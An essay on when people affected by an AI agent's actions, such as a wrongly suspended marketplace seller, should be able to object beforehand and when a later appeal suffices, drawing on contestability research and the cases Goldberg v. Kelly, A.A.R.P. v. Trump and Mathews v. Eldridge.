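# When people affected by an AI agent's action should be able to object beforehand, and when a later appeal is enough

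## Objecting before an AI agent acts and appealing afterwards

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, changing records, refusing claims and closing accounts. These actions often affect people who did not set the task. Those people can object before an action takes effect or appeal afterwards, if whoever runs the agent has given them a way to do so. Much of the practical question is which of the two a given kind of action calls for.

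Suppose an online marketplace for independent sellers uses an agent to check orders, refunds and login records for fraud, and lets it suspend a seller's account when the signs look strong enough. A seller of used camera lenses changes her bank details, logs in from a new city and receives several refund requests within a week, so the agent suspends her account. Her listings disappear, her payouts stop, and the marketplace tells buyers with open orders that she is under review. She has moved house, and one bad batch of lens adapters caused all the refund requests. She could have explained both in a short email if anyone had asked her.

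The company is the agent's *operator*, meaning the company or public body that puts an agent to work and answers for what it does. The *user* is the person who gives the agent its instructions, here an analyst on the company's fraud team. The seller is an *affected person*: anyone whose interests the action changes, whether or not they use the agent. So are the buyers still waiting for their lenses, although nobody suspects them of anything. (One person can fill two roles. A manager who tells an agent to reschedule her whole team, herself included, is both user and affected person.)

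Contesting an action means giving reasons against it to someone with the power to stop, change or reverse it. The seller makes a *prior objection* if she does this before the suspension takes effect, and a *later appeal* if she does it afterwards. She can do neither through a chat window that can only repeat the fraud policy, because it has no power over the suspension.

### How an action differs from a score

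*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) defines an AI agent as an artificial entity that acts on an objective to change the state of its environment. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the usual design as a language model surrounded by software that lets it break a goal into steps, store information and call outside tools. In a tool call, the model writes a request that another program, such as a payments service or a customer database, carries out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses "harness" for the layer between the model and these programs, which holds the agent's permissions and determines whether a proposed call goes through.

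As of late 2026, agents edit shared code, submit web forms and change customers' bookings without anyone approving each step. Shi and DiFranzo see this reduced supervision as part of what the product offers, since an agent that asked for approval at every step would save its user little work.

Suppose the marketplace had bought a fraud-scoring model instead. A high score would appear on the analyst's screen, and nothing would happen to the lens seller until the analyst acted on it. Riedl and Desai observe that systems that only produce text or images can do harm, but the harm is limited because a person has to interpret the output and act on it. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose answers people take as fact, argues that a correct figure can later contradict a wrong one, whereas an executed action has already happened.

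This distinction between scoring and acting is slightly too simple. A score that automatically triggers a block is effectively an action, and operators can reverse many executed actions. But a scoring model has a built-in pause, however short, during which somebody could call the seller, whereas with an agent somebody has to decide to add one.

The lack of a pause matters more when an agent acts quickly, because a suspension usually involves several steps. The marketplace's agent might freeze payouts, hide listings, cancel open orders, write to the buyers and then add a fraud flag to a record that other services consult, all before the seller has read her first email and can object. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will cope with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at such speed and scale. If the operator's own staff cannot keep up, an outsider who cannot see the process is even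 less likely to.

Riedl and Desai observe that computer science has mostly studied the relationship between an agent and its user or programmer, and has neglected the third parties with whom the agent deals. Agency law, the body of rules for one person acting on another's behalf, has always had to cover third parties, because a shopkeeper who sells to somebody's representative needs to know who is really buying. An AI agent can also affect people beyond those it deals with. Shi and DiFranzo mention a booking agent that cancels travel for another passenger, and a workplace agent that sends a message in an employee's name. The passenger and the employee may never have dealt with the agent, and may first learn that it exists from the result.

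### Why a user's approval is not an affected person's objection

Developers already have a familiar safeguard against unwanted actions, which is to make the agent check with its user. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) contains an unusually exact version of it. Write $\Pi(u)$ for the claims on which an instruction $u$ depends, for example that only one reservation matches the one the user asked to cancel. An action is then "licensed" if each of those claims belongs to at least one of three sets, $S$, $R$ or $D$, by the time it is too late for the user to object:

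$$\Pi(u) \subseteq S \cup R \cup D$$

A claim is in $S$ (settled) if the agent's own observations confirm it. It is in $R$ (resolved) if the agent put it to the user as an open question and, before the action, the user either decided it in favour of the action or authorised the action as it stood. It is in $D$ (disclosed) if the agent tells the user about the open point while someone can still undo the action. An agent overreaches if it acts with any claim outside all three sets.

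In the marketplace example, the analyst tells the agent to suspend the account behind the week's refund cluster. The agent finds two accounts that fit and asks which one she means, and she names the lens seller. Every claim is settled or resolved, so the suspension is fully licensed. It is also a mistake, and the condition could not have revealed that, because it protects only the analyst's chance to object. The allowance for disclosure is even odder from the seller's side. The agent could suspend her first and tell the analyst about the second account afterwards, and the action would still count as licensed as long as someone could lift the suspension. None of this is a defect in the standard, which tests whether an agent has stayed within its user's instructions, not whether the people affected could object.

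The analyst is a poor stand-in for the seller partly because the seller knows about the house move and the faulty adapters, which aren't in the company's records. A wrongful suspension also does the analyst no direct harm, while a missed fraud may harm her a good deal. Even a well-informed and generous analyst can give up only her own interests, so when she clicks "approve", she can accept the suspension on the company's behalf but not on the seller's.

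The seller did seem to consent to suspensions for fraud when she signed up to the marketplace's terms. But she did not agree that she was a fraudulent seller, which is what she would dispute.

User approval is still worth having. Shi and DiFranzo want people or institutions to focus their attention before consequential and hard-to-reverse changes, at points of high uncertainty, and where an action affects people beyond the user who delegated it. They also warn that constant approval prompts cause fatigue and superficial consent, and that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message records consent too late. The third condition covers exactly the actions at issue here, but a checkpoint can meet it even if only the operator's own people take part.

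An operator can check a case carefully before acting and still give the person affected no chance to object until afterwards. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens in Amsterdam's parking enforcement. Officers drive cars fitted with cameras, and software reads the number plates and looks them up in a national parking register. If no payment arrives within five minutes of the scan, a human inspector studies four photographs to see whether the driver was unloading or waiting at a traffic light, and checks that the software read the plate correctly. If in doubt, the inspector sends a colleague round on a scooter. The city issues the fine only after these checks. The owner can then see the photographs and appeal on a website within six weeks, but the procedure gives the driver no say before the fine is issued.

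### Five points at which people can object

People can object at several stages of an agent's life cycle, and what an objection can achieve depends a good deal on the stage.

1. *When the operator designs the system.* Sellers, or people who speak for them, can dispute what the agent should treat as a sign of fraud before it touches any account. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, collect methods for this from earlier research, among them participatory design, representative samples of those affected, and boards of volunteers or elected members. They caution that a one-off consultation can shrink to "participation theater", and that differences in power may leave participants with little real influence over the design.

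2. *When the operator sets a policy for a class of actions.* The marketplace might decide that new bank details plus a refund cluster justify immediate suspension. A sellers' association could object to that rule as a rule, whoever it catches.

3. *When one action is pending.* The agent has singled out the lens seller, and the suspension has not yet happened. If the operator sends her a notice (a message saying what is about to happen, why, and how to contest it) and places a hold on the action in the meantime, she can answer with the facts of her own case.

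4. *While the action runs.* Her payouts have stopped but the agent has not yet cancelled her open orders. An objection now cannot give her back the morning's sales, though it can stop the remaining steps. Some actions stay at this point for a long time: a suspension "pending investigation" goes on doing its work every day that it lasts.

5. *After the action.* The seller asks for her account back, and perhaps for her losses.

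Under the definitions above, only an objection to a particular action counts as a prior objection. Only objections at the third point, and those at the fourth to steps the agent has not yet taken, meet this definition. Objections to the design or the policy come earlier, but they do not concern any one seller's suspension.

The likely objector also changes from stage to stage. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of real disputes over AI systems, reports that when a system harms identifiable individuals, they usually begin the challenge themselves. Public-interest groups support them or act for whole populations exposed to diffuse harm. At the design and policy stages, no affected individual can be identified yet, so objections have to come mostly from representatives. Once an action is pending, the person it would affect can be identified and contacted, and has a strong motive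 to respond.

In public administration, the practice of hearing the affected person before making a decision is decades older than AI agents. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists features of Australian administrative law that designers of algorithmic systems might borrow. One is telling a person that a decision is likely to go against them and letting them respond before making it, which amounts to letting them object beforehand. The paper presents this as best practice, not as a rule for every decision. Its list is informal and based on the lead author's legal training and experience in government departments.

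### What researchers mean by contestability

Readers looking for guidance on pending actions in the research on "contestable AI" will find that the term is widely used, but researchers disagree about what it means. Much of the disagreement is about timing. The phrase "ex ante" is especially easy to misread, because a lawyer would probably take it to mean "before the decision".

Hirsch, Merced and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea to the field in *Designing contestability*. They were building a tool to assess and help train psychotherapists, and they proposed contestability as a principle for any system that evaluates human behaviour. A therapist should be able to correct the software's errors and record disagreement with it, especially if an employer might otherwise use the output as a crude measure of performance. As Alfrink and colleagues describe this work, contestability lets human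 controllers step in before a machine's decision takes effect. The lens seller would want the same timing. But the therapists were both the tool's users and the people it assessed, while the seller has no interface through which to correct anything. A definition built around people who can interact with the system therefore leaves out people like the seller, who never see it.

Almada (2019) argued in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* that the right to human intervention in European data-protection law has practical weaknesses, because people may lack the information to use it and the human who intervenes may bring in new biases. He proposed "contestability by design", which requires a means of contesting decisions at every stage of a system's life. People can then intervene during development, by arguing over data and modelling choices, as well as after an individual decision.

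Alfrink and colleagues use the terms in the same way. From a review of papers published between 2016 and 2021, they derived five features and six practices of systems that stay open to human intervention throughout their life cycle. Their "ex-ante safeguards", such as impact assessments, acceptance criteria and certification, belong to the earliest phase, when an organisation is working out its business case. They describe a request for human intervention as "necessarily post-hoc" because it responds to a discrete decision. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues found the same split when they surveyed the field in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024). Most work treated contestation as something that follows the system's output, and "ex-ante" referred to a design principle for which they knew of no technical solution.

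The life-cycle view leaves some room for objecting to a pending action. Alfrink and colleagues describe a second automated system, outside the operator's control, that would check every decision. If the two systems disagreed, the case would go to a human, and a decision subject could also request the check. They add that some affected people might get interactive controls, for instance to add context to the data behind a decision. An operator could use either of these before a decision takes effect. But the framework has no step at which the operator tells a particular person what is about to happen and waits for an answer. Involving people at the design stage cannot replace that step, because participants in a workshop on fraud signals could not have known that one seller would move house the following spring.

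Outside the research literature, people seem to understand contestation more simply. In 2019 the Australian government invited comments on proposed ethical principles for AI, one of which was contestability. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 of the submissions and found that a majority saw contestation as a process after the event, such as an appeal, much like the complaints procedures, ombudsmen and tribunals that already review human decisions. Among the few exceptions, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, wanted due process designed into the systems, and the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner suggested that people an algorithm may affect in future should also be able to contest it.

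This finding deserves some caution. The 65 submissions were chosen from 116 published ones because they contained words such as "contest", "appeal", "redress" or "compensation", and that search probably favours writers who already had remedies in mind. The government's paper had also described recourse as "avenues for appeal". Most of the submissions came from academics and the private sector, so they are better evidence of how institutions imagined contestation than of what a suspended seller would ask for.

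Equating contestation with appeal ignores what happens before an appeal is decided. Appeals also depend on people coming forward, and Lyons and colleagues give an example in which many did not. For four years Australia ran an automated system, now known as "robo-debt", that matched welfare payments against tax returns and sent out debt notices. In the notices, the government pressed people to prove that they owed nothing, although by law it had to prove the debt. Recipients could go to a tribunal, which overturned some of the debts on grounds that applied to the whole system, but the system kept running. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund the money only after a class action. By then thousands of people had come under financial pressure, and many of them had never contested anything.

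The narrowest and most recent definition of contestability comes from Huang and Grote (2026) in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. It requires that the person affected by a decision have information on which she can base a demand for its revocation. They use "revocation" to include review, correction, reconsideration and a rerun of the procedure. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not prove the decision wrong. They call contestability backward-looking because it aims to change a past decision, and they limit it to individual decisions that are fully automated.

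Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly to separate it from recourse and justification, which other writers conflate with it. Recourse looks forward, as when a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have got her an interview, and plans accordingly. Justification concerns whether anyone should be using the model at all, and experts and developers carry the burden of proof. For the lens seller, recourse would be advice on how to change her bank details next time without being mistaken for a thief, and justification would be an audit of the fraud model. Contesting the decision would mean saying "you have the wrong person", and each of the three calls for different information. Huang and Grote therefore prefer their account to the broader one of Alfrink and colleagues, and the separation looks useful for deciding what to explain to whom.

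Huang and Grote's definition leaves out nearly everything about procedure. A seller could receive excellent information when nobody has the power to act on it. Huang and Grote acknowledge this gap, saying that the information serves only "as a basis" and that much depends on background conditions such as the law. Their definition also deliberately excludes objections to the design or the policy, and the word "backward-looking" suggests that it doesn't cover a person who objects before anything has happened to her.

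The disagreement on this last point is smaller than it looks, because these writers count time from the *decision*, not from its effect. The choice matters little for a system that issues scores or verdicts, but it can matter a great deal for an agent. The harness separates the model's proposal to suspend an account from the execution of that proposal, and the operator can make the gap between them as long as it likes. *Never the Number* bases a safety rule on the same separation: a component that can fabricate may influence which action is proposed, but never which action is executed. In that scheme, a familiar "are you sure?" confirmation comes between the two. A seller who objects during the gap is responding to a discrete decision, as Alfrink and colleagues require, and demanding that a past decision be revoked, as Huang and Grote require, while there is still time to prevent the suspension.

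For agents, it is therefore more useful to define "before" and "after" by the moment an action takes effect. What follows is mainly about objections to pending actions, with a later appeal either replacing the objection or adding to it. Objections to a design or a policy are covered only where the complaint can't be made through a single case. How much the seller needs to be heard before her suspension takes effect depends first on how much of her loss a successful appeal could restore.

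## Can a later remedy undo the harm?

Suppose an agent's action was a mistake, and the person affected wins an appeal that takes as long as appeals usually do. If she is still only slightly worse off, a later appeal may be all she needs. If she has lost something the operator can't give back, that is a strong reason to hear her before the agent acts.

A mistake here means a *wrongful action*: one the operator would not have taken had it applied the facts and rules correctly. The loss a person bears between a wrongful action and its correction is *interim harm*. It is easy to underestimate the lens seller's, because the company can lift her suspension with a single click. But if the appeals team takes nine days to get to that click, she goes nine days without sales or payouts. (How often the agent makes such mistakes, and what waiting would cost everybody else, are separate matters.)

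### Sorting consequences, not commands

The consequences of an agent's action fall roughly into four classes.

- *Reversible.* The operator can put the person back where she was before she loses anything that matters. An agent files a seller's lenses under "kitchenware", and somebody moves them back within the hour.
- *Compensable.* The operator can't undo the consequence, but money makes up for it. A booking agent cancels the wrong passenger's seat and the airline resells it, so the company buys him a dearer seat on a flight that leaves twenty minutes later.
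- *Pausable.* The harm hasn't happened yet, or it builds up day by day, and the operator can stop it going further. An agent schedules the photographs in a closed account for deletion in thirty days.
- *Irreversible.* Neither a correction nor money restores the person's position. An agent emails an employee's medical results to her manager, who cannot unread them.

The "pausable" class overlaps with the others because it describes when the harm occurs, not whether anyone can repair it. The deletion of the photographs can be paused for thirty days, but may be irreversible after that. Pausable actions still deserve a separate class because an operator can often hold them with little inconvenience before the affected person has lost anything.

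Developers can't reliably tell from the type of command whether its harm can be undone, even though a harness can easily treat "delete" as dangerous and "edit" as safe. Suppose a coding agent edits one file, and overnight the build system sends the new version to every customer. A developer can restore the file in seconds, but that doesn't recall the release. Shi and DiFranzo make the same point about an agent that changes a code repository and also sends a message. Rollback can restore the repository, but the message stays public. Conversely, deleting a file that has a good backup may harm nobody.

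The marketplace's suspension of the lens seller has five steps, and they come apart when sorted by consequence.

| Step | How the company undoes it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze payouts | Releases the money | A late fee on her rent, or a lost flat |
| Hide listings | Shows them again | Sales she missed, which money can roughly cover |
| Cancel open orders | Cannot; buyers must order again | Lost sales, and a buyer with no lens for Saturday's wedding |
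| Tell buyers she is under review | Sends a correction | Buyers who remember only the first message |
| Add a fraud flag to a shared record | Deletes the flag | Refusals by other services that have already read it |

Three of the five steps have an exact reverse command, but reversing any of the three can still leave some harm. How much harm remains also depends on the seller. A hobbyist with a salary may barely notice a frozen payout, while someone who lives on her sales may miss the rent, and the fraud team's agent probably can't tell which kind of seller it has.

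### Three ways a later remedy fails

Sometimes nobody can restore what a person lost. An agent may have deleted the only copy, or someone outside the operator's control may now have it. The marketplace can ask another service to delete the fraud flag, but it can't make that service reopen an account.

A later remedy falls further short when money can't replace what the person lost, as with a missed funeral or a disclosed diagnosis. The operator may still owe compensation in those cases, but paying it doesn't undo the harm.

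A remedy that comes too late is probably the easiest failure for operators to overlook, because the person eventually gets everything back. If a marketplace freezes a seller's payouts and later releases them in full, its books will show no loss to her, even if she lost her flat while she waited.

### *Goldberg v. Kelly*

The central issue in the United States Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) was whether a hearing held after welfare payments stopped came too late. Twenty New Yorkers sued because officials had cut off their payments or were about to. Hearing Voices' short account of the case, *Goldberg v. Kelly*, describes two of them. John Kelly was disabled and unemployed, and the cut-off left him destitute. Angela Velez, a single parent of four, could not pay her rent and lost her home. Officials had stopped payments to another plaintiff, Juan DeJesus, because he refused counselling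 for drug addiction, though he said he didn't use drugs. His payments resumed the day after he filed his complaint.

When the plaintiffs sued, officials could stop payments without notice or a hearing. The city then adopted a procedure that still looks respectable. A caseworker with doubts had to discuss them with the recipient first. If a supervisor agreed that the recipient was no longer eligible, he sent a letter with reasons, and the recipient had seven days to submit a written statement and ask a more senior official to review the file. If that official confirmed the decision, payments stopped at once. The recipient could then ask for a "fair hearing" before an independent state officer, where she could give evidence in person and question witnesses. If she won, she received everything officials had wrongly withheld.

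The later remedy was complete, at least on paper, and the city did not dispute anyone's right to it. State rules required a hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within twelve more, but it emerged at oral argument that officials did not meet these deadlines. The Court had to decide only whether recipients must also have an evidentiary hearing *before* their payments stopped.

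In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court decided that officials must offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments. Its main reason was that welfare pays for food, clothing, housing and medical care, so stopping it during a dispute about eligibility may deprive someone who qualifies of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court contrasted welfare recipients with blacklisted contractors, dismissed government employees and taxpayers refused an exemption, who lose something valuable but usually not their subsistence.

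It added that a person who has to spend her days finding food is in a poor position to fight a bureaucracy. The harm people suffer before an appeal can therefore make them less able to pursue one. An operator that sees few appeals after freezing people's incomes should not assume that the freezes were correct.

The city argued that stopping payments promptly saved public money, and that holding hearings afterwards would mean fewer of them, because most recipients accepted a cut-off without challenge. The Court accepted that prior hearings would cost more, and that the state could probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people while their hearings were pending. Either rule would therefore leave someone with a loss that could not be recovered. But the state could reduce its loss by holding hearings quickly, and it had its own interest in keeping eligible people fed. The Court found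 that these considerations clearly outweighed the expense.

It did not ask for a trial. The hearing had one job, which was to check the grounds for the cut-off well enough to prevent a mistake, and it needed six elements:

1. timely notice that sets out the reasons for the proposed cut-off;
2. a chance to confront and cross-examine adverse witnesses;
3. a chance to present arguments and evidence orally to the person who decides;
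4. permission to bring a lawyer, although the state need not supply one;
5. a decision that rests only on the rules and the evidence from the hearing, with reasons;
6. an impartial decision maker who took no part in the decision under review.

New York's procedure failed mainly on the second and third of these, since recipients could not appear before the official who made the final decision. Written statements were not enough, because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. The caseworker could not speak for them either, having usually gathered the facts against them. The Court did not object to the seven days' notice itself. It noted that the state could avoid holding two hearings by continuing to pay until the full hearing was over.

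Justice Hugo Black, one of three dissenters, thought the Court had made the government helpless against people who were cheating it. He reasoned that with more than nine million Americans receiving public assistance, officials working in haste had surely put some on the rolls by mistake, and the government now had to keep paying them money it "does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe". He also found nothing in the Constitution about weighing a recipient's need against the state's budget. He thought the majority had enacted its own sense of fairness and given no indication of how it would weigh such interests in the next case.

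Later in the dissent, as reproduced by FindLaw, he observed that people who stop paying a disputed debt normally leave the other side to sue. He knew of no other case in which the law made someone keep paying a claimant who could never repay and had posted no bond. He also predicted that the ruling would eventually hurt the poor. If need justified a hearing before the cut-off, it would also justify full judicial review before the cut-off, and then free lawyers. An agency that must keep paying until a lawsuit ends has an obvious motive to be slower to start paying.

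Black was right that the state's loss was real and often final, and the majority said as much. But the family's loss is different in kind, because it can lose its home if a payment is wrongly stopped, while the state loses a small part of a large budget if one wrongly continues. His prediction that procedure would keep growing looks weaker, since six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a hearing before disability benefits were stopped. His worry that required hearings would slow initial approval does apply to AI agents. A marketplace that had to hear every seller before suspending her might well demand more documents before letting anyone sell.

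*Goldberg* interprets a constitutional clause that binds governments, not private marketplaces, and it concerns people with nothing to fall back on, so citing it for every frozen account would be a stretch. But its reasoning about the wait applies no matter who stops the money. Whether later compensation can undo the harm of a freeze can depend on whether the person has savings to live on in the meantime.

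### Irreparable harm and removal from the country

When someone asks a judge to stop an act before trial, the judge also has to decide how much a later remedy could repair. American courts usually consider four things: whether the person asking is likely to win, whether she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an order, how the order would burden the other side, and whether it would serve the public interest. Harm is *irreparable* if a final judgment could not adequately make up for it. Losing money usually doesn't qualify, because the court can order repayment later. Judges may make an exception if the loss would put a company out of business.

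The recipients in *Goldberg* had lost only money that the state would repay, so the idea that a later remedy can undo a loss of money is only a rule of thumb. It assumes that the person can get by until the repayment arrives.

In the Supreme Court case *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025), there might have been no later remedy at all. In March 2025 President Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 statute, to remove Venezuelan citizens whom the government identified as members of the gang Tren de Aragua. In an earlier case, all nine justices had agreed that the detainees must have notice early enough to seek habeas relief, which means asking a judge whether the government may lawfully hold and remove them.

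Lawyers for detainees in northern Texas asked a district judge to temporarily block their removal, and he refused on 17 April. The detainees said officers handed out removal notices hours later and told them they would leave "tonight or tomorrow". The lawyers filed an emergency motion at 12:34 the next morning, asked for a ruling at 12:48 in the afternoon, and appealed at 3:02. At a hearing in Washington that evening, the government promised to remove nobody that day but reserved the right to start the next day, which meant from one minute past midnight. Later evidence suggested that it had already driven detainees to an airport that afternoon and brought them back. Shortly before midnight in Texas, the Supreme Court ordered the government not to remove any of the detainees for the time being.

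In its full opinion of 16 May, the Supreme Court held that roughly 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to contest the removal, "surely does not pass muster". The detainees needed enough time and information to contact a lawyer, file a petition and pursue it. Their interests were especially weighty because the government had told another court that it could not bring back a man it had deported in error to a prison in El Salvador. It had also argued that American courts had no power to order relief once a person was in foreign custody.

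(The government did bring that man, Kilmar Abrego Garcia, back to the United States in June 2025, to face criminal charges. A consequence can evidently be reversible in principle while the only party able to reverse it says that it can't. For the person in the prison, the distinction is of little use until that party changes its mind.)

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented. He thought that the Court had no jurisdiction, that the evidence of an imminent removal was "sketchy", and that the district judge had reasonably waited for the government's reply. The evidence was thin. It consisted of four declarations, one of them a lawyer's report of what a detainee had heard from officers. But the majority answered that courts customarily grant temporary relief on less complete evidence than a trial requires, because such relief only preserves the parties' positions while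 the case continues. That seems right where the harm may be irreversible. If the judge waits for better evidence and the planes leave, a ruling for the detainees may come too late to help them. An operator could reason the same way about a hold, which should require much less proof than a final decision in the objector's favour.

The Court also saw a problem with the government's position that each detainee should go to court individually to enforce the right to notice, because people who have received no notice can hardly sue for it. The same problem would defeat any system in which an agent pauses only when an affected person asks it to, since people can't ask it to pause an action they haven't heard of.

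In *A.A.R.P.*, the justices did not rule on whether the removals were lawful, and they sent the question of how much notice is enough back to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. In September 2025 two of the three judges on a Fifth Circuit panel accepted a revised notice procedure on the record before them, but the full court agreed to rehear the case and vacated that ruling. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, then dismissed the appeal as moot. The government had already removed all three named petitioners under ordinary immigration law, as the Supreme Court had expressly allowed, so the court could no longer give them effective relief. The legal scholar Vladeck, writing in August 2026, found no public sign that anyone had been removed under the 1798 Act since 15 March 2025. He gives much of the credit to the Supreme Court's insistence on notice and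 a hearing.

### How many agent actions are irreversible

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, made by customers' software built on the company's Claude models. Claude itself labelled the calls, and 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% of all the sampled calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound.

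The 0.8% is a share of calls and not of tasks. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 100 calls would contain at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-0.008)^{100}\approx 0.55$$

They are surely not spread evenly, so the 55% only illustrates how a tiny share of calls could affect a large share of tasks. Nearly half the sampled calls came from software engineering, where agents edit the same files repeatedly, and Anthropic acknowledges that sampling by call over-represents such work. The results may be quite different for agents that handle fraud or insurance claims. Anthropic also could not tell whether some of the actions were real or part of a test.

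The figure has a more serious limitation for people other than the user, because Claude judged each call separately, from the context visible around it, and could not follow a sequence of actions through to its result. Claude would probably classify a command that suspends a seller as reversible, because another command can lift the suspension, and the call would not show that her rent is due on Friday. A single message to forty buyers counts as one call. The figure may also overstate harm, since most emails to customers hurt nobody even though they cannot be unsent. The human involved in 73% of the calls may not be someone the action affects.

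Little public information exists on whether operators could repair the harm that occurs. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described the connection to tools, two a means of recovery, and one a way to contest an action. The sample was not meant to be representative, and Shi and DiFranzo point out that operators may have controls they don't publish. Still, a buyer of such a system would often have to ask the vendor what can be undone.

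### Questions for classifying an action

An operator can sort a kind of action by working through these questions before it lets an agent take it:

1. Who, apart from the user, would be worse off if this action were wrong?
2. What would each of them have lost by the time an appeal succeeded? (Use the time appeals have actually taken, not the time the policy promises.)
3. Can the operator restore that loss itself, or does it depend on somebody else's cooperation?
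4. If nobody can restore it, would money leave the person about as well off as before?
5. Could she manage until the remedy arrived? If the operator doesn't know, it should picture the worst-placed person whom the action is likely to reach.
6. Would the loss make it harder for her to appeal?
7. Can the operator hold the action, or only its most damaging step, until she has answered?

In the lens seller's suspension, hiding her listings for a day costs her sales that the company can estimate and repay. The emails to her buyers and the shared fraud flag are much harder to take back, so on this test the company should let her explain before taking those two steps. Whether the payout freeze should also wait depends on whether she can pay her rent without the money, which the company could ask her.

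## Weighing wrongful actions against delay and cost

If the marketplace waits to hear from the lens seller before suspending her, it must also wait before suspending real thieves, because it can't yet tell whether she is one. Buyers may lose money in the meantime, and somebody has to read the replies. So even when a later appeal can't undo the harm of a wrongful action, an operator has to weigh that harm against the losses and extra work that waiting would cause. American courts make this comparison with a test that the Supreme Court set out in 1976, in a case about disability benefits. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), in *The New Due Process*, criticise the law that developed around the test but confirm that the test still governs.

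### *Mathews v. Eldridge*

George Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in 1968 for chronic anxiety and a strained back, and doctors later found that he also had diabetes. In March 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire. He replied that he had not improved, and named the doctors who had treated him. The agency got reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded that his disability ended in May. It gave its reasons, including that his diabetes was under control, and offered him time to send more evidence.

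Eldridge wrote back that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency stood by its conclusion. In July the federal Social Security Administration told him his benefits would stop after that month.

He could then ask the state agency to reconsider. If he lost again, he could have a full hearing before an administrative law judge, with witnesses and a lawyer if he wanted one. If he won, he would get all his back pay, but the decision after the hearing came more than a year after the cut-off. Eldridge sued instead, arguing that the hearing had to come first, as it did for the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. Two lower courts agreed with him, but the Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to two.

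Writing for the majority, Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, named three factors for courts to weigh:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would probably help;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would require.

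Powell saw Eldridge's private interest as having an uninterrupted income while he waited. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg* had the same interest, but theirs was stronger because only people in need qualified for welfare. Disability insurance didn't depend on need, so a recipient might have savings, a pension or a working spouse. If he became destitute, he could apply for other public aid. Powell admitted that the contrast "can be overstated". Someone too disabled to work can't take a temporary job to fill the gap, and half of disabled workers' families had less than $940 in cash and investments in 1965.

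The risk of error also looked smaller than in *Goldberg*. Welfare decisions often depended on whether somebody was telling the truth, which is hard to judge on paper. Disability decisions mostly depended on reports from doctors, who are used to presenting their findings in writing. Eldridge had also learned the agency's tentative conclusion and its reasons before the cut-off, and his representative could inspect the whole file, so he could aim his reply at the points the agency thought decisive.

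On the government's side, Powell expected nearly everyone to ask for a prior hearing if benefits continued until then. The government would recover little of what it paid in the meantime to people who turned out not to qualify, which might leave less money for those who did. He also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who had designed the procedure.

Justice William Brennan dissented, saying it was speculative that a disabled worker would suffer only a limited loss. There were indications that after Eldridge's benefits were cut off, a lender foreclosed on the family's home and their furniture was repossessed, so that the couple and their children slept in one bed. Powell's opinion doesn't discuss this. In assessing the risk of error, Powell wrote that procedural rules should fit most cases, not the rare exceptions. That is sensible when one rule has to cover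 thousands of people, but the Court had little evidence of how rare the Eldridges' hardship was.

In *Mathews*, Eldridge could object before his benefits stopped by answering the agency's letter. The Court denied him only a full hearing beforehand. An operator that cites the case as authority for acting first and hearing appeals later would be leaving out that earlier chance to object. The lens seller had neither a chance to object nor a hearing before her suspension. A marketplace that wanted to copy the procedure in *Mathews* would have to write to her before suspending her, tell her about the bank details, the login and the refunds, and read her answer.

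Congress later weighed the same interests and reached a different result. Kubitschek recounts in *A Re-evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge* (1989) that stopping disability payments before a hearing proved harmful and unpopular. A 1983 law let recipients keep their payments until an administrative law judge had ruled. The law was temporary, but Congress had extended it three times by 1988.

### How one record gave 58.6% and 3.3%

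In *Mathews*, Eldridge's supporters cited figures showing that reviewers reversed the agency 58.6% of the time, while the government cited a rate of 3.3%. Both figures were correct, because each side calculated its rate from a different group of cases.

According to Powell, reviewers eventually reversed 12.2% of all the agency's benefit denials, or 122 of every 1,000. About three quarters of those 122 people won at reconsideration, which typically took two months. The government excluded them because their wait had been fairly short, which lowered the rate to 3.3%, or 33 people. The 58.6% figure was the success rate among people who lost at reconsideration and appealed again. If the 33 winners were 58.6% of that group, only about 56 people had appealed again, though this estimate is rough because the rates may not describe exactly the same population. The 3.3% rate is much lower because it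 divides the same 33 successes by all 1,000 denials.

Neither percentage is the chance that a cut-off was wrong. People who persist through two rounds of appeal probably have better cases than most, so 58.6% is likely far too high for everyone else. The 3.3% figure counts everyone who gave up as correctly refused, and it omits people who had gone without money for a couple of months.

Powell gave neither figure much weight, for another reason. Recipients could add evidence at every stage, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases in 1973 involved a new medical examination. A reversal might therefore mean the reviewer had seen better evidence, rather than that the agency had misjudged the evidence it had. He called the rates relevant but "certainly not controlling".

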